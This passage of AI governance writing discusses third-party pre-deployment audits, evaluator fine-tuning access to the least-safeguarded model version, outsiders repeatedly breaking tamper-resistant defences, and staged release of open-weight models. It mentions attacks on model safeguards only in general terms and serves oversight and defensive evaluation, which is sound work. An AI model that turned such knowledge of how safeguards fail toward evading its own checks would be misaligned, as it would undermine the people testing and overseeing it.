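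Independent testing has the broadest support. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures, and third-party audits before deployment were among the three that stood out as effective and feasible. The record of tamper-resistant defences is better evidence than expert opinion, because outsiders have repeatedly found weaknesses that the developers' own tests missed. Evaluators need enough access to fine-tune the model, because prompting alone can't measure what fine-tuning would reveal. The Code requires developers to give evaluation teams adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, but a developer that can't find qualified outside evaluators may go without them.

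For an open-weight model, a defensible rule would probably require scores on several metrics, a generous attack budget, and outside testers who choose some of the attacks. The testing would have to happen before the parameters are public. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, starting with a limited group of users, which would give evaluators time to test the model while the developer can still change the safeguards or cancel the release.
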